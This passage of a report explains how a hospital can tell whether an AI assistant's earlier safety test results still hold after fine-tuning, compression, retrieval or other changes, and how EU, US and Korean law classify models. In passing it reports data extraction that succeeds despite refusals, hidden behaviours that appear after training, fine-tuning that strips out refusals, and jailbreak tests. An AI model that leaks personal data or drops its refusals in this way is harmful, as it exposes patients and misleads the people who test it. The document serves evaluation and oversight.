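Some increases appeared only under stronger tests. The Mistral model refused every direct request for private data both before and after its safety training. But when Meng and colleagues prompted it with real names and examples of matching email addresses, the share of correct addresses rose from 33.8% to 54.1%. In a version of Llama 3.2 1B, successful extraction rose from 20.0% to 22.6%, while the share of direct requests it did not refuse fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, so a hospital that tested only with direct requests would have recorded an improvement in privacy.

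The side effects also depended on the model, so results for one model are a poor guide to another. The same preference training moved the 1-billion-parameter Llama's judgements about privacy 28.3% further from people's, but brought the 8-billion-parameter version's 8.9% closer. But training against bias made privacy scores worse in 14 of 17 comparisons, while training for privacy made bias scores worse in only 5 of 15. Extraction tests therefore deserve priority after a repair for bias.

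Any further training might have caused such increases, so Meng and colleagues ran a control for four of them. They trained the original models on school mathematics, with the same learning rate, number of steps and batch size. In two cases the risk fell. In the other two it rose by less than it had after the training against bias, in one case by 19.9% instead of 56.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore explain part of some increases, but not all of them. The four cases were chosen because the risk had risen, which tends to exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of training.

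Developers may be able to limit the damage. Meng and colleagues looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity lowered one risk while raising another. They froze the weights of 52 to 165 such neurons and repeated the training. In five selected cases, this removed between 35% and 196% of the unwanted increase. (A figure above 100% means the risk ended below its original level.)

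The experiment tested small models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, without filters or other safeguards around them, and relied on automated scoring. The five runs differed only in the sampling of answers, and several released models got the same score every time, to three decimal places. With so little variation, almost any difference would be statistically significant. A significant result therefore shows that two particular sets of weights behave differently on these prompts, but not that repeating the training would have the same effect.

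### A result belongs to one set of weights

Repeating a training run with the same setup can give very different results. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, fine-tuned nine models to detect hallucinated answers, using four amounts of training data. They repeated each of the 36 combinations 59 times, for 2,124 runs. The runs with RoBERTa-large and 2,000 examples differed only in their random seed. Most reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, several of them close to chance.

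A hallucination detector from a failed training run may flag nothing, which looks the same as an assistant that never hallucinates. If a hospital retrains its detector every month, it should test each new version on answers that the detector ought to flag. Developers are unlikely to document this problem. Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and found none whose model card stated how often training fails. Even after 59 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 5%.

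### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

An assessor who wants to reuse old results needs some measure of how much a change has altered the model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) studied this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They asked when a modified model should count as a new model under the AI Act. They propose either measuring the change in behaviour directly or predicting it from facts about the modification. They set no threshold because they consider that a policy choice.

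One direct method compares capability profiles, which rate a model's level in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the original profile C and the modified profile C′ is the sum of the absolute differences:

d = Σ |C_i − C′_i|

If the levels change from (4, 3, 5, 2) to (4, 2, 5, 1), the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour this sum because the distances for successive modifications add up to the total distance from the original, provided that each capability keeps moving in the same direction. If one modification raises a level by 1 and the next lowers it by 1, the distance from the original returns to zero.

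Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to comparisons of individual answers because the law defines general-purpose models by the breadth of what they can do. These profiles are too coarse for assessing hallucination, bias and privacy, because a model can keep all its capabilities and still become more likely to guess or to disclose a record. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding such propensities to the profile but leave this for future work.

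The other direct method compares the two models' answers to the same questions, which can reveal changes that don't show up in overall scores. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes an experiment by Dutta and colleagues in which quantisation changed 5–13.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 13–21% of responses on three bias tests changed even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Datasets were equally likely to become more or less biased. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* also cites research on 50 quantised models in which overall bias scores moved by less than 2%, while differences between demographic groups reached 18.6%. A hospital that compared only overall scores could miss that its compressed assistant now treats one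 group worse.

### CAPA

Some answers will match by chance, particularly when both models are accurate. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025, corrects for this on multiple-choice tests:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and then averages the sums over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would achieve:

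c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) · average of 1/(m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and m is the number of options. A CAPA of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose a hospital asks an assistant 1,000 questions with four options each, before and after compression, and records only the chosen options. Both versions get 800 right. The compressed version has lost 100 of the original's right answers and gained 100 others. Both versions get the remaining 100 questions wrong, choosing the same wrong option on 80 of them. The observed agreement is (700 + 80)/1,000 = 0.78, and the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 0.653. CAPA is therefore

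(0.78 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.37

although accuracy has not changed at all.

Comparing a model's probabilities can reveal a shift before any answer changes. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (*Before the Flip*, 2026) found that 4-bit quantisation changed 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about pictures, but could still move the scores behind the answers. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA predicted the effects of model similarity better when it used probabilities than when it used only the chosen options.

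CAPA is harder to interpret when it is calculated from probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to the right option on every four-option question and divides the rest equally among the other three. If it is compared with an exact copy of itself, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.653, so CAPA is 0. An assessor should therefore first calculate CAPA for the original model against itself and use that value as the baseline for "no change".

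CAPA also doesn't distinguish a corrected mistake from a new one, so the assessor needs to count separately the answers that got better and those that got worse. It suits multiple-choice questions, and a version for other formats remains untested. For an assistant that writes summaries, clinicians will have to compare the summaries from before and after the change.

### Predicting change from the size of the modification

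Direct comparison takes time, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies for change that are quicker to measure. These include a modification's cost, the computing power it uses, the amount and variety of its data, and the strength of the method, such as the number of bits that quantisation removes. If the outputs stay identical, modifications such as a new file format or a faster way of doing the same calculations cannot alter a model's behaviour, so they need no prediction.

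For other changes, the proxies need to be validated. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest varying one kind of modification systematically, for example by compressing several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, and measuring how much each profile changes. They did not run this experiment. If it showed that a proxy predicted the changes well, a regulator could set a threshold for that proxy.

Existing results suggest that the computing power used to change a model will poorly predict the effect on safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared fine-tuning on harmless human-written answers with fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the same questions. The model's own answers led to much less harmful behaviour, although the training procedure was the same. Any rule based on computing power has this weakness, including the EU's threshold for modified models.

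Examining the training data may work better. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that predicts unintended behaviour before training. For one hidden behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the method predicted a rate of 23.2%, while searches for suspicious keywords or meanings predicted 0%. The actual rate after training was 63.4%. The method detected the risk but underestimated the rate by almost two thirds, so a hospital could use it to reject training data but not to skip a test.

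### When the EU code lets a provider reuse an assessment

The EU's voluntary code of practice has a more formal rule in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which deals with systemic risks such as help with biological weapons. The rule does not cover hospitals, but they can adapt its logic.

A provider begins with a "safe reference model", which has to meet these conditions for the risk in question:

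- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The code assumes this for the provider's own models.
- The provider has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

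Another model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets a further set:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could happen.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The provider may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

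The provider must leave a margin for measurement error and missing information. In return, it can skip some work, including the independent external evaluation. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

The code treats a model as a family of versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A provider assessing systemic risk must consider these versions together, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. But when the provider compares two models, each "model" means a single version, which is close to the idea of a configuration.

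Providers do not have to repeat assessments that still fit the risk. They must update their report if something materially undermines its conclusion, such as further post-training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a new use, a serious incident or a better test. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

A hospital can keep the structure of the rule but should replace the capability benchmarks with its own tests of hallucination, bias and privacy, because side effects on bias and privacy may not show up in capability scores. All 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and none gained more than 0.1 points. Nearly all of them would have passed a test of general capability, yet each had at least one significant change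 in another risk. The condition on propensities covers such changes only if the provider knows about them.

### When two changes interact

Testing each change separately can also fail, because one change may alter the effect of another. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 harmful requests to each of four versions of its assistant and counts the unsafe answers.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
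|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 2% | 4% |
| **Fine-tuned model** | 3% | 12% |

Fine-tuning alone adds 1 percentage point and retrieval alone adds 2. If the effects simply added up, the combined version would give unsafe answers 5% of the time. The interaction is the difference between that prediction and the actual result:

interaction = 12 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 7 points

Multiplying the effects does not explain the result either, since 2% × 1.5 × 2 is only 6%. Perhaps fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, but the model lacked the facts to answer many of the requests until retrieval supplied them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser similarly found that a model that was safe without documents could be unsafe when given them.

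An interaction combines the sampling errors of all four versions, so measuring it takes more data than measuring a single rate. With 1,000 requests per version, the 95% margin of error here is about 2.7 points. With 100, it would be about 8.6 points, and the tester could not rule out chance as the cause of the 7 points.

The benefits of changes can interact too. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested combinations of components in retrieval systems. Based on their separate effects, three changes were expected to improve the ranking of search results by 47%. Together they improved it by only 17%, probably because they partly did the same job. For faithfulness to the retrieved documents, the predicted improvement was 28% and the actual one was 32%. The researchers had decided in advance to call interactions widespread if pairs of components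 explained at least 20% of the variation in faithfulness, and the results fell short of that. Interactions are therefore worth looking for, but an assessor need not assume that every pair of components has one.

Faithfulness was highest with certain hallucination and quality checks switched off, because those checks could prompt revisions that removed useful evidence (14 of 15 passages in one example). The best design also depended on the size of the document collection. A simpler system ranked documents best with 5,000 or 15,000 documents, but a more elaborate one did best from 25,000 up and was 13.7% better at 200,000. A hospital's old comparison of designs can therefore go out of date just because its archive has grown. The tests used at most 200 questions each, all in English, so the exact crossover may not apply elsewhere.

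### A rule for choosing what to retest

Suppose the hospital's assistant has six optional components: fine-tuning, retrieval, image input, memory, an email tool and an output filter. Each can be on or off, which gives 2⁶ = 64 configurations. If a full round of tests on one configuration takes two days, testing all 64 would take 128 days. Levy and colleagues had 30,720 possible combinations and planned to run 242, chosen to estimate the effect of every component and every pair of components. They ran only 167, too few to estimate the effects of all the pairs together.

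A hospital needs evidence only about the configurations it will run, including any that take over when a component fails. After a change, it can proceed as follows.

1. Record what changed and which configuration last had a full round of tests. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a useful sample record. It reports that fine-tuning cut a model's urgent-care recommendations from 29.0% to 10.8%, and it also lists what nobody has yet investigated.
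2. Run a short check of every risk on the complete new configuration, including at least one strong privacy test. The check must be large enough to detect a change that matters. With 50 attempts, a tester would miss a leak rate of 2% more than a third of the time.
3. Repeat in full every test whose result the change could plausibly affect, using the table below.
4. Keep another old result only if the parts of the configuration behind it are unchanged, the short check agrees with it and the test itself is still sound. If any of this is unknown, repeat the test.
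5. If a risk has risen, switch off one component at a time to find the cause.

| Change | Repeat in full | Results that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, fine-tuning or merging | Every test that depends on the model's answers | Permission checks made before the search |
| Compression | Answer-by-answer comparisons, paired bias tests, and extraction of anything the developer tried to remove | Permission checks made before the search |
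| System prompt | Abstention, refusals and paired bias tests | Extraction from the weights alone |
| Documents or search software | Retrieval and permission tests, and paired bias tests with live search | Extraction from the weights alone |
| New tool | Privacy and refusal tests with the tool attached | Extraction from the weights alone |
| Filter or access rule | Leaks, and wrongful refusals for each group | Tests with all safeguards off |
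| Host | Test of whether the model is the same, and a review of data retention | Tests of the model's answers, if the new host's model and settings match |

In the fine-tuning and retrieval example, step 5 would be enough to find the problem. Removing fine-tuning cuts unsafe answers from 12% to 4%, and removing retrieval instead cuts them to 3%. The two reductions add up to 17 points, more than the original 12%, which is a sign that the components interact. The hospital then needs to test the version with neither component to complete the two-by-two table. With six components, this search takes at most six extra configurations and a few pairs, instead of all 64 combinations.

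Removing one component at a time can hide the effect of overlapping safeguards. If an access rule and an output filter both stop the same leak, switching off either one still leaves the leak blocked, so each looks unnecessary. The hospital should also switch off such safeguards together, in a test copy of the system with invented patient records.

Small changes can also accumulate. Suppose the hospital accepts any update that raises the leak rate by less than 0.5 percentage points. Ten updates that each add 0.3 points would all pass, yet together they would add 3 points. The hospital should compare each new version with the last one that had a full round of tests, not just with the version before it. Once the leak rate has risen by 0.5 points since that round, the hospital should repeat the full round.

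## How laws classify models

Lawmakers classify models to decide who has which duties, and thousands of organisations must be able to apply the classification before anyone has run a test. Laws therefore sort models by things that are easier to establish than behaviour, such as the computing power used in training, the number of users or the intended use. A hospital choosing which tests to repeat can instead ask how a change could affect its AI assistant.

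The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Both schemes can apply to the hospital's assistant, because the Act can classify its model by how it was built and the whole assistant by how staff use it.

### The EU's thresholds for models

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters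 on a large amount of data. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the threshold.

The compute threshold is only a first indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify. Training compute also depends on the amount of training text, so a small model can exceed the threshold when a larger one does not. In the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls short at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters, trained on 11 times as much text, exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

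The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is at least as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training starts.

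A provider can contest the classification with evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. But the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for leaving a model out of the class, because it considers that the risk remains and needs managing. The level that counts as "most advanced" rises over time.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power, the model's capability (including benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools) and its reach. Under the annex, a model's reach is presumed to give it a high impact once it is available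 to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a fairly modest model could be designated because many companies depend on it.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. An assessor can check this list to see whether the Commission has designated a model, since computing power alone doesn't show this.

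### Estimating the training compute

For some dense large language models (those that use all their parameters for every token), the European Commission suggests the approximation

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A dense 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

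This is about seven times the threshold for a general-purpose model and about a fourteenth of the threshold for presumed systemic risk.

If the number of tokens is unknown, the provider can estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. Either estimate may be off by up to 30%.

Which compute counts depends on the threshold. For the 10^23 threshold, only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts. For the 10^25 threshold, providers must include nearly all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If they merge several models, they add the compute that went into the weights they combined. If they train on synthetic text that is not public, they add the compute used to generate all of it, even the text they discarded. They don't have to count the compute used to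 train a teacher model.

These rules can have odd results for distilled models. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter student on 3 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 500 billion parameters. The training takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating text takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, so if the developer kept one token in four, producing all 12 trillion took

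2 × (5 × 10^11) × (12 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

The Act would then presume that the student poses systemic risk. If the same text were publicly accessible, the developer would not have to count the compute used to generate it, and the total would be 1.4 × 10^23. Two students with identical weights could therefore be classified differently.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The European Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Instruction tuning, quantisation and later updates by that provider do not legally create a new model, however much they change test results. One legal "model" can therefore cover many configurations that an assessor has to test separately.

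A downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who modifies the model, becomes the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes

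6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17

which is 500,000 times below the threshold. Even five passes through the data would leave it 100,000 times below. Since P is the same in both calculations, the rule amounts to asking whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means 5 trillion.

A modifier who doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback value.

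| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification | Equivalent for an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 trillion tokens |
| Original compute unknown, no systemic risk | A third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 700 billion tokens |
| Original compute unknown, systemic risk | A third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 70 trillion tokens |

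In this example, the threshold is about seven times lower when the original compute is unknown. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore create duties for others, though a hospital's fine-tuning would still fall far below any of these figures.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including its new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Act presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties for such models. Keeping the model in-house does not always avoid these duties, because using it in processes essential to a service for other people can count as placing it on the market. When a model is fine-tuned through a developer's API, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who modified it.

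### Small changes with large effects

One objection to the one-third rule is that compute is a poor guide to how a modification changes a model's behaviour. Light fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and compression can undo a privacy repair, yet both use far less than a third of the original compute.

The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change a model significantly. This is plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it doesn't imply that smaller modifications change a model only slightly. The rule also seems to allow changes to accumulate. If four companies in turn each modified a model using 30% of the original compute, together they would use more compute than the original developer did, but on a literal reading of the rule, none would become a provider.

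The best argument for the rule is that it is easy to apply. A small company can estimate its compute in a few minutes before it starts fine-tuning, whereas a full set of behavioural tests could cost more than the fine-tuning itself. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a response to the Commission's consultation, calls capability evaluations the best measure but accepts that a compute threshold could provide legal certainty in the near term.

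For most models, a new provider has to write documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. Requiring this of every clinic that fine-tunes a model would not better protect patients from a wrong dose.

The objection is stronger for models with systemic risk, since their providers must assess and reduce that risk. Someone who removes the refusals from such a model with 10 million tokens of training would normally take on none of these duties. The European Commission shifts the duties to the modifier when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is a lot to expect once the weights are public.

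The guidelines leave some room for exceptions, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. The European Commission's FAQ page is firmer and says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

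The rule is a reasonable way to decide who must file documents, but a poor way to judge safety. A hospital that learns its fine-tuned model is legally not a new model still doesn't know whether the old test results apply. The reference-model test in the EU's code of practice is closer to what the hospital needs because it covers propensities and safeguards as well as capabilities.

The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so a hospital may receive less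 documentation with a downloaded open-source model than with a commercial one.

### High-risk uses and substantial modification

The Act's other scheme classifies systems by their use, not by training compute. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to uses with little or no risk. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. One model can therefore be part of systems at different risk levels.

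| Use of the same model | Likely class | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot about medieval history | Not high-risk, but users must know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ranking applicants for nursing jobs | High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Recommending doses, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk product under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

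The two later dates come from an amendment to the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament notes that only one of the missing standards had appeared by October.

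High-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start to apply can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. This gives a vendor a reason to keep an old model in its product, even if a newer one makes fewer mistakes. A hospital buying such a system should ask whether the vendor has put off updates for this reason.

Once a high-risk system is subject to the rules, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to it becomes its provider. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Anyone who gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk also becomes that system's provider.

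The test for whether a change makes an organisation the provider of a high-risk system sets no minimum amount of computation. Suppose a hospital buys an assistant for summarising records, then adds one line to the system prompt telling it to rank emergency patients by urgency. This takes no training, yet the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system. Fine-tuning the assistant on radiology vocabulary might have no such effect if the vendor had planned for and assessed the change in advance. This test fits the evidence about small changes much better than a compute threshold does, but it takes judgement to apply, and two lawyers may disagree about whether a change was foreseen.

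The European Parliament and Council also removed an obstacle to bias testing. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amended Act extends this permission to deployers and to other systems and models, with the same safeguards. A hospital may therefore have a legal basis for checking whether its assistant treats real patients of different ethnic groups equally.

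### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. Companies that train such models must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks by events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

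SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's compute total, so a frontier model keeps that status after small changes. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it used, or plans to use, enough compute to meet the threshold itself. A hospital that fine-tunes a frontier model therefore takes on no duties under the law. SB 53 has no special rule for distillation, so a small model distilled from a frontier model is unlikely to qualify as one.

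New York at first treated distillation differently. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments, including the $500 million revenue test, to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. Developers of distilled models should check the amended definition rather than summaries of the original bill.

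The US federal government first gained access to models before release through agreements with particular companies. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before and after their release. Such agreements don't need a compute threshold because the two sides can name the models, but they don't cover developers who haven't signed one.

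South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines both of the EU's approaches. It imposes safety duties on systems that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train and meet further conditions about how advanced they are and how they affect people. It also defines "high-impact" AI by use, including healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. A hospital's assistant could therefore count as high-impact even if its model was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

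| Law | Main basis for classification | Effect of light fine-tuning by another party |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Compute and range of tasks | Normally none, below one third of the original compute |
| EU, systemic risk | Compute, capability or reach | Normally none, below one third of the original compute |
| EU, high-risk systems | Intended use | Can make the modifier a provider if it changes the purpose or compliance |
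| California SB 53 | Compute, then revenue | None for a modifier who uses little compute |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Intended use | Depends on the use |

None of the compute thresholds measures hallucination, bias or privacy exposure, so a model far below all of them can still give a patient a made-up drug allergy or leak the patient's address.

### When weights count as personal data

Data protection law can apply to a model of any size. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so whether it covers a model's weights depends on which kind they contain. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights hold only fragments and statistical relationships.

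The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more cautious view in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and authorities must examine each case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely either that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it or that a user could obtain such data by asking it questions, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

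The Board's test fits the technical evidence better than Hamburg's general argument. GPT-J-6B reproduced hundreds of real email addresses, so splitting an address into fragments during training doesn't prevent a model from reassembling it. But a model trained on personal data has not necessarily memorised all of it.

The opinion gives no figure for how unlikely extraction must be, and even thousands of attempts without a leak can't show that the extraction rate is zero. The Board expects more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can reach, because the public model faces more kinds of attack. Refusals in an ordinary chat are therefore weak evidence that downloadable weights are anonymous.

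Later developments have made the question harder. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with names replaced by codes are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because that can depend on whether the holder could reasonably identify anyone. By that reasoning, a fragment of a medical note might be anonymous to an outsider but identify a patient to the hospital that wrote it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the GDPR, in a separate bill from the AI amendments. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed that change in February 2026.

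A hospital's duties depend partly on whether the model it uses contains personal data. If a developer trained a model unlawfully on personal data but the finished model is anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, though it does apply to any new personal data that users enter. If the model contains personal data, the hospital should investigate before deploying it whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own patients' notes should protect the weights as it protects the notes, unless strong extraction tests support treating the weights as anonymous.

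## Assigning a risk class, with a worked example

A hospital can use a legal category to identify its duties, but not to decide whether its assistant is safe enough to switch on. To make that decision, it needs its own risk classes, each tied to an action. It can borrow from several existing voluntary schemes, although none was designed for this decision.

### Capability tiers

Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Most set capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. A High model needs strong safeguards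 before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

"Severe harm" here means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A wrong dose or a leaked patient record falls far below that threshold, and OpenAI leaves such harms to its other safety work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier in April, but that tier also concerns dangers such as weapons and misaligned models. Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches neither tier acceptable to deploy, but that judgment does not establish whether a hospital can safely use the model to write discharge summaries.

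A capability tier also gives little information about who can use the capability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as the company's first Critical model because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get the model within days, but that its strongest cyber capabilities would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers. The Critical tier therefore covered at least two configurations with very different access.

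Astra also exposed a gap in the 2025 framework, which had no safeguard standard for Critical models and called for a halt to development until OpenAI had written one. In August 2026, with Astra close to the threshold, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some training and acknowledged the need for an approach beyond the framework. An organisation should decide what its top class requires before any system reaches it.

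### Profiles, deployment types and grades

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a process instead of tiers. In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST advises organisations to set their own risk tolerance, estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, and document any risk they cannot measure. A NIST "profile" adapts this advice to one kind of technology. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed profile for developers of large models. NIST has also been developing control overlays, which are sets of security measures for particular uses of AI. Profiles and overlays help an organisation decide what to do, but two hospitals could follow the same profile and reach opposite decisions about the same assistant.

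Hashemi Natanzi and Tang classify by type of deployment. They rate a public chatbot without tools as medium priority, a fine-tuned specialist model as medium-high, and both an assistant that searches private documents and the distribution of an open model as high. They argue that access to tools and the authority to act often predict risk better than a model's size does. Their table takes minutes to use and lists the first safeguards to install. But it mainly covers security, and a system's priority stays the same when its safeguards improve unless someone adjusts it by judgement. For example, a hospital assistant rated high would still be rated high after the hospital fixed its access rules.

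Graded benchmarks measure behaviour. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 private test prompts per language and grades chat systems from Poor to Excellent. *AILuminate* lists 12 hazard categories, including privacy, hate and specialised advice on health. A system graded "Good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as a reference, which MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes as a composite of two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

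Because the grade is relative to a reference, it can change even when the system does not. Suppose a system gives violating responses to 0.6% of prompts. It is graded Good against a reference with a rate of 0.5%, but Fair against one with a rate of 0.3%. The test covers only single exchanges, which is why MLCommons left out bias. In a separate jailbreak test of 39 models, MLCommons found that all scored worse than on their ordinary safety ratings. Buyers should also ask whether a grade covers a bare model or a system with its filters, since the benchmark can test either, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

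| Scheme | What it classifies | What it captures | What a hospital would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
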